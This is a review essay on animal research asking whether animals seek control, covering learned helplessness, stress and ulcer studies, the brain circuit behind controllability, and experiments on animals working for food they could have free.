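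Schuster and Rachlin's pigeons faced a similar conflict between food and shock, but their uncontrollable shocks came without warnings, and the birds showed no preference. Together, the two experiments suggest that Scheuer and Greenberg's rats were attracted by the warnings and the safe periods between them, rather than trying to avoid control. The comparison is only rough, since one experiment used rats and the other pigeons.

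Scheuer and Greenberg also question the changeover procedure, because a rat in the middle of a series of shocks is already anxious and may press the lever to escape from wherever it is. They want more experiments in which animals choose before any shocks begin. The same doubt applies to Abbott's rats, though an urge to escape should have made them press the changeover lever more, and they hardly used it.

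None of these experiments shows that animals prefer to control a shock when they would receive the same shocks without control. The rats and pigeons used control when it reduced the shocks, and the rats went to some trouble for periods of safety, but they showed no sign of wanting control beyond that. Even so, uncontrollable shock can harm a rat more than the same amount of shock that it can end. The experiments were also small, and control usually meant extra work or less food and water, so a preference for control as slight as the pigeons' preference for a second key could easily have gone unnoticed.

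## Does harm from uncontrollable stress show a desire for control?

There is much better evidence that uncontrollable shock harms animals than that animals seek control, and some arguments for a drive for control draw on this evidence of harm. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* reports Leotti and colleagues' view that making choices has become a biological imperative, partly because a diminished sense of control can lead to abnormal behaviour. This argument works only if animals want whatever protects them from this harm.

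### Dogs that stopped trying

The research began by accident, according to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023). Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 pairings of a tone and a shock. Most of the dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks in a shuttle box, where they only had to jump a barrier between two compartments to end the shock. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, suspected that the dogs gave up because nothing they did had affected the earlier shocks.

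In 1967, Seligman and Maier ran an experiment with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group hung in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group was yoked to a dog in the first, so it received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. The next day, all the dogs were put in a shuttle box, where they could escape shock by jumping a barrier. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped, while the other two groups readily jumped the barrier. Since the first group had received the same shocks as the yoked dogs, shock alone could not explain the failure to escape.

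Between 1965 and 1969, researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock. About 100 of them did not learn to escape later shocks by jumping over a barrier, whereas only about 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks failed. The other third escaped normally, and no dogs fell between the two groups. A dog that failed typically ran around for 30 seconds, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped. These dogs were physically able to jump, because they sometimes crossed the barrier between trials and often bounded across when someone opened the door on the far side at the end of a session. Three of them began to escape on their own only after an experimenter had dragged them across the box 20, 35 and 50 times respectively.

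Maier and Seligman called this learned helplessness. They argued that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference and expected the same in the new box, so they had less reason to try and found it harder to learn from a successful escape. Some dogs escaped once and then went back to sitting through the shocks.

This theory doesn't require a desire for control. A dog that wanted only to stop the pain would also give up if it had learned that nothing would stop it.

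### When rats become helpless

Rats were harder to make helpless. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats given inescapable shock could still learn to end a later shock by pressing a bar once. They did badly only when they had to press it three times, which rats without earlier shocks learned well. In a shuttle box, half the previously shocked rats failed to learn to cross twice, while all the control rats learned.

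One rival explanation was that the rats had learned to hold still during the inescapable shocks, perhaps because moving made the shocks worse, and that this habit made the harder tasks difficult. To test this, Maier and Testa still required two crossings but switched off the shock for one second after the first. The task took as much effort as before, but the previously shocked rats learned it as well as rats that had never been shocked. When the experimenters required only one crossing but delayed the end of the shock by at least a second, the previously shocked rats learned poorly. Learning depended on how easily a rat could connect its action with the relief, and a habit of holding still would not explain that.

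### Ulcers in the monkeys with control

An earlier experiment had suggested that control was harmful. In 1958, Joseph Brady and his colleagues gave shocks to pairs of monkeys. One monkey in each pair, the "executive", could avoid the shocks by pressing a bar. Its yoked partner received the same shocks but could not prevent them. All four executives developed stomach ulcers and died, while their partners developed none.

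Brady did not assign the monkeys at random. He started all eight on the executive schedule, and the first four to press the bar became the executives. Maier and Seligman point out that more emotional monkeys may start pressing sooner when shocked, so Brady may have given control to the four monkeys most likely to get ulcers. With random assignment, the result would have been quite good evidence. If four of the eight monkeys were going to develop ulcers whatever happened to them, chance would make all four of them executives only once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to pick four monkeys out of eight.

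Jay Weiss repeated the experiment with rats, assigning them at random to the three groups, and got the opposite result from Brady. Rats that could control the shock had fewer and less severe ulcers than their yoked partners. The yoked rats also lost more weight, defecated more and drank less. In *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease* (1972), Weiss identified psychological factors as the main cause of the ulcers.

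Control doesn't always protect the stomach, however. *Effects of coping behavior on gastric lesions in rats* (Tsuda, Tanaka and colleagues, 1983) compared shocks that followed a light, shocks that followed a light and a tone, and shocks without any signal. Rats with control had fewer ulcers than their yoked partners in the first two conditions, but control made no difference without a signal. The light alone also reduced ulcers in rats without control. So predictability, which rats will press a lever to get, accounts for some of the protection, and control may not work without it. Unshocked rats had hardly any ulcers, so control reduced the damage but didn't come close to preventing it.

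*Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer*, a review of this research, attributes many early ulcer results to faulty design or to animals starving themselves. Weiss avoided Brady's error by assigning rats at random, but self-starvation is harder to rule out. His yoked rats lost more weight, and if they also ate less, this could have made their ulcers worse, in which case lack of control would still have caused the harm, but less directly.

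### The theory reversed

In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that they had the learning backwards. They had assumed that animals learn to be helpless, and that controllable shock is harmless because it lacks this lesson. The brain research that Maier had done since then suggested that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged shock and that animals learn control, which prevents it. As Baratta and his co-authors describe it, the process in rats has four steps:

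1. Prolonged shock excites cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These cells use the chemical messenger serotonin. The inputs that excite them are equally active whether or not the rat has control.
2. The cells release serotonin in other parts of the brain, where it increases fear and inhibits escape. The rat becomes passive without having learned anything about control.
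3. If an action ends the shock, a circuit that includes the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects the connection between the two.
4. Cells in that cortex then activate inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which quiet the serotonin cells.

The new theory explains why helplessness often wears off. Serotonin cells have receptors that limit the cells' activity, and inescapable shock makes these receptors less sensitive for a few days. This fits the finding that the dogs failed to escape 24 hours after a single session but behaved normally after 48 hours.

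This explanation fits some of the older rat results less well. In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman reported that rats given one session of inescapable shock still failed to escape 168 hours later. Rats given four sessions soon after weaning still failed at 90 days of age. A brake that recovers within days doesn't explain this, so learning that nothing works may contribute to some long-lasting cases.

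### Turning the protection on and off

Most experiments on this circuit used male rats with shock electrodes on their tails. One rat could end each shock by turning a small wheel with its front paws. Its yoked partner's wheel did nothing, and a third rat received no shock. The experimenters then changed the activity of particular brain areas and tested whether the rats later became passive or unusually fearful.

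| Rats | Could they end the shock? | Were they protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Males | yes | yes |
| Males, yoked | no | no |
| Males, medial prefrontal cortex silenced | yes | no |
| Males, yoked, medial prefrontal cortex activated | no | yes |
| Females | yes | no |
| Females, one type of dopamine receptor blocked in the prefrontal cortex | yes | yes |

The rats with a silenced cortex learned to turn the wheel as quickly as the others, and turning it ended their shocks just as well, but they still became helpless. The yoked rats with an activated cortex had no control, yet they escaped normally in the later test. These two results are the best evidence for the revised theory, because they show that the cortical activity matters and that control doesn't protect the rat without it. Experiments at the other end of the circuit provide similar evidence. Destroying the dorsal raphe nucleus prevents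 the effects of inescapable shock, and activating its serotonin cells with a drug produces those effects without any shock.

Unexpectedly, female rats turned the wheel as well as males but got no protection from it. They seem to have learned the response as a habit, using a different part of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning actions, than males did. An animal can act out of habit without tracking whether the action still causes the result. Dopamine in the females' prefrontal cortex also stayed high throughout the session, whereas in males it rose only briefly. When the experimenters blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, the females relied less on the habit system, and control protected them.

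Control can also protect a rat from later stress, which Maier and Seligman call immunization. In one experiment, rats that had controlled shocks were less affected by defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat took place on a different floor with different experimenters. In another, control over shock at 35 days of age protected rats from inescapable shock 56 days later. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex during either the controlled shock or the later stress removed the protection. Activating it without any shock did not protect the rats, so protection apparently requires stress and cortical activity together.

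*Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, still uses this circuit to explain why controllable stress does little harm. Brain imaging in people gives some indirect support for this explanation. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports the effect in its title, and *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* links the same part of the brain to expecting control. Silencing this cortex in rats showed that it causes the protection, which imaging alone can't show.

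### Benefiting from control and wanting it

In the wheel experiments, female rats and males with a silenced cortex worked to end the shock as effectively as the rats that benefited from control, but did not benefit themselves. Ending the shock was reason enough to turn the wheel, whether or not it protected the rat later. We therefore can't tell whether a rat also wants control from the fact that it turns a wheel to stop a shock, or from its good health afterwards.

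Another difficulty is that animals deprived of food or water usually work harder to get it. If animals wanted control in the same way, the yoked dogs should have been especially keen to jump the barrier once jumping worked, but they tried less than other dogs. By contrast, rats that had controlled a shock tried harder than usual. A week later, they held a warm spot on a cold floor against other rats for longer than their yoked partners or unshocked rats. Control seems to teach animals that effort works, and animals without it become less willing to try.

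This doesn't rule out a desire for control, because passivity could suppress it. A severely depressed person may stop eating without having lost the need for food. The results of a 1969 experiment by Stroebel look more like the effects of a thwarted desire. Rhesus monkeys learned to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and controlled loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. Stroebel then pulled the lever back so that the monkeys could see it but not press it, and stopped all the unpleasant events. The monkeys at first responded frantically. Later they became weak and listless, their fur became matted, and some pulled out their hair or spent hours catching imaginary insects.

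The result is striking because the monkeys had lost control without suffering any more heat, noise or shock. But they could not know that the danger was over, and an animal that expects another shock has good reason to want its lever back, even if it cares only about avoiding shock. The important comparison would be with monkeys that lost the same lever after learning that the unpleasant events had stopped for good.

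Results from health measures are also mixed. Monkeys that could avoid a noise had lower cortisol than those that couldn't, as if control had made the whole experience less stressful. In rats, however, escapable and inescapable shocks raise stress hormones equally, and both reduce rats' liking for sugar water and their daily running. Baratta and colleagues conclude that control changes only the behaviour that depends on particular circuits, and doesn't make shock less unpleasant in general. If so, a rat may have little reason to prefer a controllable shock at the time, even if control leaves it better off the next day.

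There is some evidence that people like having control. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, associate the perception of control with more activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. This activity could reflect pleasure in control or relief at being safer. In an experiment by Glass and Singer, students listened to loud noise and had a button that they believed would stop it. The experimenters had asked them not to press it, and none did, but they performed as well on later tasks as students who had turned the noise off. Believing they could stop it was enough to get this benefit, perhaps because it assured them that the noise would never become unbearable.

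A direct test would use the sex difference in rats. If rats seek control because it protects them, males should have a stronger preference than females for shocks they can end, and blocking the dopamine receptors should strengthen the females' preference. If both sexes were indifferent, as Abbott's rats were, that would suggest that control protects rats without their seeking it.

### Growing up with control

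Shock experiments show what happens when animals can't control something bad. Joffe, Rawson and Mulick (1973) instead studied control over ordinary parts of life. They raised some rats in cages where pressing levers produced food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats got the same food, water and lighting changes regardless of what they did. When placed in an open arena, which is a standard test of fearfulness, the rats raised with control explored more and defecated less than the yoked rats.

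Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) gave one group of infant rhesus monkeys devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. A second group received these whenever the first group did. The monkeys with control were less afraid of a toy monster and explored an unfamiliar playroom more readily.

In both experiments, control helped animals that had not been given a series of shocks, so its benefits are not limited to escaping pain. But a working lever also gives a young animal something to practise and lets it predict when food will come. Neither experiment tested whether the animals would have chosen the cage with the working levers.

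Food that arrives regardless of behaviour can also make animals slower to learn. Welker (1974) found that pigeons that had received such food took longer to learn to press a treadle for food than pigeons that had earned it by pecking a key. The difference was larger when each meal required three presses. The free food may have taught the birds that their actions didn't matter, or it may have taught them to wait by the food hopper, which makes sense when food arrives by itself.

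### More space for captive animals

Zoo animals have few choices, and several studies have found that their behaviour improves when they have more. When Ross gave polar bears access to private dens, they played together more and showed less stereotypic behaviour, such as repetitive pacing. Gorillas and chimpanzees showed signs of better mood when they could choose between indoor and outdoor areas.

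When the dens were open, the bears used them only 2% more of the time. Englund and Cronin take this to suggest that the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens. But if the figure means 2% of the day, that is almost half an hour, which could matter a great deal to a bear trying to get away from another bear. Time spent is also a poor measure of value. Englund and Cronin themselves describe American minks that spent far more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths but worked much harder to reach the baths. The minks' cortisol rose only when they couldn't get to the baths.

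Opening a door adds choices, but it also gives an animal more room, other smells and temperatures, and a place to hide from visitors or companions. Confinement takes all of these away at once, so we can't tell from a confined animal's distress which of them it misses. Even in the laboratory, restraint may have effects of its own. Bracewell and Black found that restraining rats without shocking them made them slower to learn to escape, though other researchers found no such effect in rats or dogs. The three-group design accounts for this by restraining all the animals in the same way, but a zoo that opens a den has no equivalent comparison.

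An experiment with marmosets came closer to isolating the effect of control. The monkeys' activity and scent marking suggested that extra light or heat improved their welfare, and that being able to operate the light or heat themselves improved it further. A yoked control would make the comparison fairer, because a marmoset with its own switch can warm itself exactly when it is cold. Zookeepers could set up a yoked control for the polar bears by recording when each bear goes into its den, then opening the den only at those times on later days.

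## Which animals work for food they could have free?

A marmoset that operates its own heater gets warmth as well as control. An animal that presses a lever for food beside a full dish gets only food it could have had for free, so this behaviour, called contrafreeloading, looks like better evidence that animals value their own actions. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many animals do it. Researchers give very different answers, and much of their disagreement is about what to count. According to the UC Davis announcement *Cats Prefer to Get Free Meals Rather Than Work for Them*, most animals prefer to work for their food. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* (Smith, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) calls the behaviour "rarely exhibited".

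### The first experiments

Jensen (1963) trained about 200 rats to press a bar for food pellets. Different groups made between 40 and 1,280 rewarded presses in training, and then each rat had one day when it could press for food or eat free food. Jensen concluded that rats prefer pressing. But Taylor (1972), in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon*, points out that only rats with more than 640 rewarded presses in training got over half their food by pressing.

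*Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* (Neuringer, 1969) reported that pigeons pecked a disc for grain, and rats pressed a lever for pellets, while the same food was freely available. The pigeons were not hungry and stayed in the chamber around the clock. They soon stopped pecking when pecking no longer produced grain, so they were not doing it just for the exercise. Neuringer concluded that producing food "can serve as its own motivation". *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* (Carder and Berkowitz, 1970) found that rats preferred earned food as long as the work was not too demanding.

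Taylor tried to replicate this preference with 25 hungry rats and failed. Each rat first made 1,000 rewarded bar presses and spent a day with only a dish of pellets, so that both sources were familiar. It then had both the bar and the dish for 20 minutes a day over 15 days. The rats slightly favoured the dish on the first day and favoured it more as the days went on. Only three of the 25 preferred to work. In a second experiment, 25 thirsty rats could work for water or drink it free. None preferred to work, and by the end they took about 95% of their water from the free supply.

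Taylor's rats had more training than Jensen's 640-press group and less than the 1,280-press group, so they may have had slightly too little to develop a preference for pressing. But too little training wouldn't explain why they lost interest in the bar from day to day. Taylor suspects that Jensen's rats would have lost interest too if they had been given more than one day to choose. Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, also found that most rats preferred free food. But Taylor accepts that rats will press a bar for some of their food when they don't have to, and nobody has seriously challenged that.

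### What counts as contrafreeloading

Researchers use "contrafreeloading" for at least three findings: an animal earns some of its food while free food is available, earns more than it takes free, or goes to the earned food first. The first is the lowest standard. It makes sense because, according to optimal foraging theory, animals should get the most energy for the least effort, so an animal with free food shouldn't work at all. But a rat that earns 5% of its pellets meets this standard even though it hardly prefers working.

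Whether a cat named Benedict counts as working for food he could have free depends on the standard. *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021) reports an experiment in which pet cats were given equal amounts of their usual dry food in a tray and in a plastic puzzle, which they had to scoop the food out of with a paw. Over ten trials, Benedict ate 83 grams from each. He therefore meets the lowest standard, and he meets the middle one if it requires an animal to get at least half its food by working, but not if it requires more than half. He never ate from the puzzle first, but he spent 87% of his feeding time there, and some researchers use time as their measure.

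Time is a poor measure when the work is slow. Benedict spent about 33 seconds at the puzzle for each gram he ate from it, compared with 5 seconds at the tray. At those rates, a cat that got only 13% of its food from the puzzle would still spend half its feeding time there.

The amount eaten can also mislead. Benedict ate the same amount from the tray and the puzzle, which suggests that he finished everything he was given. A greedy cat with no interest in puzzles would do the same, emptying the tray and then eating the only food left, which isn't contrafreeloading. Across all the cats, those that ate more from the tray also tended to eat more from the puzzle, as we would expect if appetite explained much of the difference between cats.

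### Cats and dogs

Twenty cats began the experiment, but three refused to eat from the puzzle during training, which left 17. None of the 17 ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Delgado and colleagues classified four cats, including Benedict, as contrafreeloaders, five as weak contrafreeloaders and eight as freeloaders. As a group, the cats got 26% of their food from the puzzle, a figure calculated from the table of individual results.

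A 1971 experiment by Koffer and Coulson had given cats a reputation as the one species that won't work for food they can have free. They trained six laboratory cats to touch a switch for food, and all six ate the free food before working. But they kept the cats at 85–90% of their normal weight, and hunger makes many animals less willing to work when they can eat right away. Delgado's cats were on their normal rations at home and still mostly took the free food.

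Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, ran a similar experiment with 38 dogs. Instead of a puzzle they used a snuffle mat, which hides food among strips of fleece. Fourteen dogs ate everything in every trial, so the amount eaten would have shown little. The researchers instead recorded which feeder each dog went to first. Thirty dogs went to the mat first at least once in about ten trials, but only one, Karma, did so often enough to count as having a preference. Karma chose it first in eight trials out of ten, which may have been chance, because about two of the 38 dogs would have scored that high if they had all picked at random. But 22 dogs went to the mat first in a fifth of trials or fewer, and that is far more dogs than chance would produce.

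Rothkoff and colleagues conclude that dogs are willing to work but don't prefer to, and that cats contrafreeload unusually weakly. They note that only five of Delgado's 17 cats chose to work before eating free food. However, that number counts cats that *ate* from the puzzle first, whereas the number for dogs includes any dog that sniffed or touched the mat first. Delgado and colleagues also recorded first sniffs and touches, and on that measure, the only one both experiments used, there is almost no difference between cats and dogs. Fourteen of the 17 cats (82%) went to the puzzle first at least once, compared with 79% of the dogs. The average cat went to the puzzle first in 23% of trials, and the average dog went to the mat first in 26%.

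All 38 dogs at some point left a tray that still had food in it, spent at least two seconds at the mat, and then went back to the tray. They did this about once per trial on average, so they didn't go to the mat only when the tray was empty, though two seconds of sniffing takes little effort.

### Bears

The results for grizzly bears are weaker than later papers suggest. In *Contrafreeloading in grizzly bears*, McGowan, Robbins and colleagues (2010) gave four captive bears apples and salmon, both loose and frozen in blocks of ice. In a second experiment, they gave six bears loose apples and apples in a cardboard box. The bears ate more free food than earned food in both experiments. Only two of the four ate any food they got out of the ice, and five of the six ate apples from the boxes.

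The six grizzly bears spent an average of 1,060 seconds on loose apples and 524 seconds handling boxes with apples in them, although with so few bears that difference may not be reliable. Delgado and colleagues and a more recent paper on budgerigars both cite the reverse, that the bears spent more time on boxed food than on free food. *Contrafreeloading in grizzly bears* emphasised that the bears spent much longer on boxes with apples than on empty boxes, on which they spent 105 seconds. This shows that they were after the apples, or at least interested in them, and were not just playing with cardboard. McGowan's (2007) dissertation, *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading*, which also covered the bears, reports that they did not always eat what they got out.

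The same dissertation has some of the better evidence that an animal wants the chance to work. The experiment made various resources increasingly hard for mice to reach, and the mice were most motivated to reach a place where they could contrafreeload and another with items that had no food value.

### Parrots, budgerigars and pigeons

Smith and colleagues tested eight kea, a playful parrot from New Zealand, and compared them with four Grey parrots from an earlier experiment. Each bird chose between an open cup and one with a lid it had to pop off. When both cups held the same food, the kea chose the lidded one in 39–50% of trials. Three of the Greys chose it in only 26–36%, but the fourth chose it in 87%. None of the eight kea preferred to work, and as a group they chose the lid slightly less often than chance, although Rothkoff and colleagues list kea among the species that prefer to work.

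The kea weren't averse to lids. They chose the lidded cup 67% of the time when both cups were empty, and 90% of the time when it held the better food. But they chose it in only 8% of trials when the better food was in the open cup, so opening a lid was worth less to them than getting slightly better food.

Van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij gave Grey parrots much longer to choose in *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* (2023). For four weeks, 21 birds lived with two bowls of pellets and two pipes from which they had to pick pellets through holes. Each of the four held nearly a day's food. The 11 healthy birds got 39% of their food from the pipes and spent half their foraging time there. The other 10, which habitually damaged their own feathers, got 21% from the pipes. When fresh food arrived, most birds ate from a bowl first and went to the pipes later.

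Budgerigars' first choices were more even. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, tested 12 birds with three containers: one with uncovered grain, one with grain under wood shavings, and one with plastic wrap over the shavings. When the birds were not hungry, they went first to the harder of two containers 31 times and to the easier one 25 times. Tao and colleagues classified six birds as strong contrafreeloaders because these birds spent more than half their time at the harder container. Four of Delgado's cats would also qualify by that rule.

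These figures overstate how much the budgerigars contrafreeloaded, because they include trials in which the birds chose between shavings with plastic wrap and shavings without it. Those trials offered no free food, so the birds could not contrafreeload. Without those trials, and across all levels of hunger, the birds went to the free food first 71 times and the covered food first 56 times. They also often failed to get any food from the wrapped container, so they were not always eating while they were there.

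In *Pigeons Consistently Prefer Easy Over Harder Access to Food* (Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün, 2018), 16 pigeons could eat from a bowl of uncovered grain or from one in which sawdust covered the grain. They pecked far more in the uncovered bowl and reached it sooner, whether the bowls held a lot of grain or a little. In a second experiment, 15 birds spent six sessions with only the sawdust bowl before they got a choice, and they still preferred the uncovered grain. Half the birds in each experiment received pramipexole, a drug that mimics dopamine and makes rats work more for food they could have free. The drug did not make the pigeons prefer the sawdust bowl, and at a higher dose they took longer to approach it.

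| Experiment | Animals | Work | Earned food | Where they went first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 25 rats | press a bar | over half in 3 rats | those 3 pressed almost at once |
| Anselme and colleagues | 16 pigeons, then 15 | clear sawdust | fewer pecks than at free food | free food |
| McGowan and colleagues | 6 bears | open a box | less than free food; 5 bears ate some | not measured |
| Smith and colleagues | 8 kea | pop a lid | chosen in 44% of trials | one choice per trial |
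| Van Zeeland and colleagues | 11 healthy Grey parrots | pick pellets from a pipe | 39% | mostly free food |
| Delgado and colleagues | 17 cats | scoop from a puzzle | 26%; over half in none | puzzle in 23% of trials |
| Rothkoff and colleagues | 38 dogs | search a mat | not a useful measure | mat in 26% of trials |
| Tao and colleagues | 12 budgerigars | clear shavings, some under plastic | not measured | covered food in 44% of choices |

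### Do the species really differ?

In every row of the table, most of the animals did some work they could have avoided, or at least approached it, but no group as a whole preferred to work. The cats don't stand out much, since they earned about as large a share of their food as the feather-damaging parrots did.

The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the species. Smith and colleagues also offered walnuts with and without shells. The kea had popped lids more often than most of the Greys, but they chose the nut in its shell only 13 times out of 160, while two of the five Greys preferred to crack their own. The kind of work may matter for pigeons too. Anselme and colleagues point out that pecking a key takes a pigeon almost no effort and may be rewarding in itself, whereas pigeons seldom sweep debris aside to find food in nature. This could explain why Neuringer's pigeons worked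 and theirs mostly didn't.

They nonetheless suspect that foraging effort motivates pigeons less than it does rodents, and cite gerbils that ate from a bowl of 200 seeds mixed with sand when a bowl of 1,000 loose seeds stood nearby. But most of Taylor's rats, which are also rodents, took the free pellets. And according to *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*, gerbils prefer the harder source when the food is hidden but the easier one when they can see both.

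Short tests probably underestimate how willing animals are to work for food. The Grey parrots ate from a bowl before they turned to the pipes, and most of Taylor's rats pressed more as each session went on. If animals eat free food while they are hungriest and work afterwards, a short trial will mainly record them eating the free food. The parrots had all day, while the cats had 30 minutes per trial, the rats 20 and the pigeons and dogs 15. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that their cats might have used the puzzle more if it had been there all day.

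Captivity may have the opposite effect, by making any task attractive to an animal with little else to do. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in either bare or stimulating surroundings, then gave them about a month with free pellets and a lever they could press for food. The rats from bare surroundings quickly learned to press and came to prefer earned food. The others never learned, so their failure to work doesn't show that they preferred free food. Still, the result is a reason for caution about van Zeeland's parrots, which spent the experiment alone in cages with no toys except the pipes, whereas pet cats and dogs usually have more to do.

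Training has less consistent effects than Jensen's results suggest. Practice with the sawdust bowl didn't change the pigeons' preference, and previous experience with food puzzles made no significant difference to the cats or dogs. Trained budgerigars did spend more of their time at the wrapped container, but only when the alternative also required work. They could open the container about twice as often as untrained birds, so they may have spent more time there because they were better at opening it.

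There is better evidence for an effect of domestication, at least in chickens. Delgado and colleagues describe an experiment in which white leghorns, bred for laying eggs, contrafreeloaded less than red jungle fowl, their wild ancestors. This comparison is fairer than one between a cat and a parrot, because the birds are closely related and did the same task. But domestication can't be the whole explanation, since the kea and the bears were not domesticated and didn't prefer to work either.

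Delgado and colleagues also suggest that cats work less because they hunt by ambush and spend little energy on searching. But budgerigars and pigeons search for their food, and neither clearly preferred to work for it in these experiments. Results also conflict within species. In Rothkoff and colleagues' list, rats preferred earned food in five of seven studies, pigs in one of two, and domestic chickens in two of five. For nine of the 20 animals on the list, including pigeons and grizzly bears, they found no study that assessed preference.

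## What explains working for food that is free?

Van Zeeland's Grey parrots usually ate from a bowl first and worked at the pipes later. An animal that has already eaten loses little by working, so even a small benefit could explain why it works. Researchers have suggested that the benefit is information, an interesting noise, something to do, or the pleasure of the foraging movements. Control is another possibility, and to test it we need to know how much the others explain.

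### Checking on the poorer source

Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argue that animals work for food to keep their knowledge of food sources up to date, a hypothesis called information primacy. The source that requires work is worse than the free food today, but it may unexpectedly become the best place to feed, and an animal that samples it now and then will find out if it does.

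A small example shows when sampling pays. Suppose that a dish gives an animal 10 units of food a day, while a harder source nearby usually gives 6. Occasionally the harder source becomes rich, giving 14 units a day for ten days. To find out, the animal has to feed there for a tenth of a day. If nothing has changed, this costs it 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4 units. If the source is rich, the animal gains 4 units a day for ten days, or 40 units. With a chance p that the source has become rich, checking pays when:

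p × 40 > (1 − p) × 0.4, or p > 0.01

A 1% chance is therefore enough. The threshold is higher if the change won't last or if the animal is hungry.

| Situation | Gain if the source is rich | Loss if it isn't | Checking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source stays rich for ten days | 40 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Source stays rich for one day | 4 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Ten days, but food today is worth ten times as much as food later | 76 | 4 | 5% |

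Inglis and his co-authors built their own model with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the animal is hungry" can be partly true. A simple rule would be that an animal works if it is uncertain about the source and not hungry. When two conditions are joined by "and", fuzzy logic usually takes the lower of their values. If uncertainty is 0.7 and hunger is 0.2, "not hungry" is 0.8 and the tendency to work is 0.7. If hunger rises to 0.9, "not hungry" falls to 0.1, and so does the tendency to work.

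The hypothesis doesn't easily explain large amounts of work. In the example, a tenth of a day is enough to learn everything, so an animal that gets half its food from the poorer source is doing far more than it needs to. An animal should also soon lose interest in a laboratory lever that always delivers the same pellet, because it has no reason to expect a change.

### Starlings and hidden food

If animals work to find out what a source contains, they should work less when they can see inside it. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, tested this with eight wild-caught birds. Each bird had a dish of turkey feed and a second dish that held 50 grams of the same feed mixed with 400 grams of sand. To reach the second dish's contents, the bird had to pierce a plastic membrane with its beak. The birds ate more from the free dish when the membrane was transparent, but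 more from the sand when it was opaque. Forkman had found the same pattern in gerbils three years earlier.

The two membranes were equally easy to pierce, and in training the birds had eaten about the same amount through each. A separate test found no sign that they could smell the feed. So they did the same work for the same food under both covers, and had the same control over getting it. A drive for control would therefore not make them prefer the opaque cover. Nor would a liking for probing, which the biologist Alex Kacelnik had proposed to explain earlier results with starlings. Either motive could still explain why the birds did some work for food under the transparent cover.

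But the birds had four days with each arrangement, which should have been plenty of time to learn what was under the plastic. Bean and colleagues suggest that the birds kept checking because their own feeding changed the amount left. A starling would then have to notice the loss of less than a gram from a 450-gram dish, which seems unlikely. Perhaps starlings enjoy finding hidden food, whether or not it teaches them anything about the dish.

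A second experiment tested what the birds had learned. For an hour a day over three days, twelve other starlings had access to four dishes with differently coloured rims. The dishes contained pure feed, 25% feed, 12.5% feed and only sand. The experimenters then took away the best dish and filled the others with plain sand. Nine of the twelve birds went first to the dish that had been second best, and nine of eleven did so when the experiment was repeated. If the birds had picked at random, about four would have chosen that dish each time.

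The birds had clearly learned something useful, but they may not have needed to work so much to learn it. When the experimenters withheld food for eight hours beforehand, the share of food that the birds took from the sandy dishes fell from about 34% to 14% (calculated from the group averages). Nine of twelve still passed the test, compared with seven of ten that had not gone hungry. In four of Bean and colleagues' five comparisons, birds that chose the right dish had previously worked more than birds that didn't, but none of these differences was significant. A starling may be able to learn all it needs from a few mouthfuls. If so, seeking information would explain why the birds tried the sand, but not why some took nearly all their food from it in the earlier three-day sessions.

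Experiments that vary how much a food source changes are harder to interpret. Forkman's gerbils worked less when the amount of food varied greatly from one session to the next, and he suggested that information about such a place is soon out of date. Bean and colleagues point out that the hypothesis could equally explain the opposite result, because animals have nothing new to learn from a source that never changes. The example above allows for both, since checking is pointless if p is zero and gains little if a change lasts only a day. Sampling should therefore peak at some moderate rate of change, and an experiment that compares only two rates can't test this.

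Mishima (2016), in *A review of researches on animal's "work"*, describes an experiment in which Inglis and Shepherd trained wild rats to press two levers for food, then put an unpleasant drug in the food from one of them. In three tests, the rats made about 65%, 30% and 40% of their presses on the lever for the drugged food. They ate about half of the drugged food they obtained in the first test and about a tenth in the others. Inglis and Shepherd concluded that the rats were gathering information, since it matters to a rat whether food is safe. But a rat that presses a lever from habit, or because it likes making pellets appear, would also end up with food it didn't want.

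### Lights and clicks

A lever press or a peck usually produces more than food, such as a click, a light, the hum of a motor and the sight of a pellet dropping. A dish of free food produces none of these. In a 1977 review, Osborne distinguished two ways these events could keep an animal working. They may have become conditioned reinforcers if they accompanied food during training. Otherwise, the animal may simply like a change in what it sees and hears.

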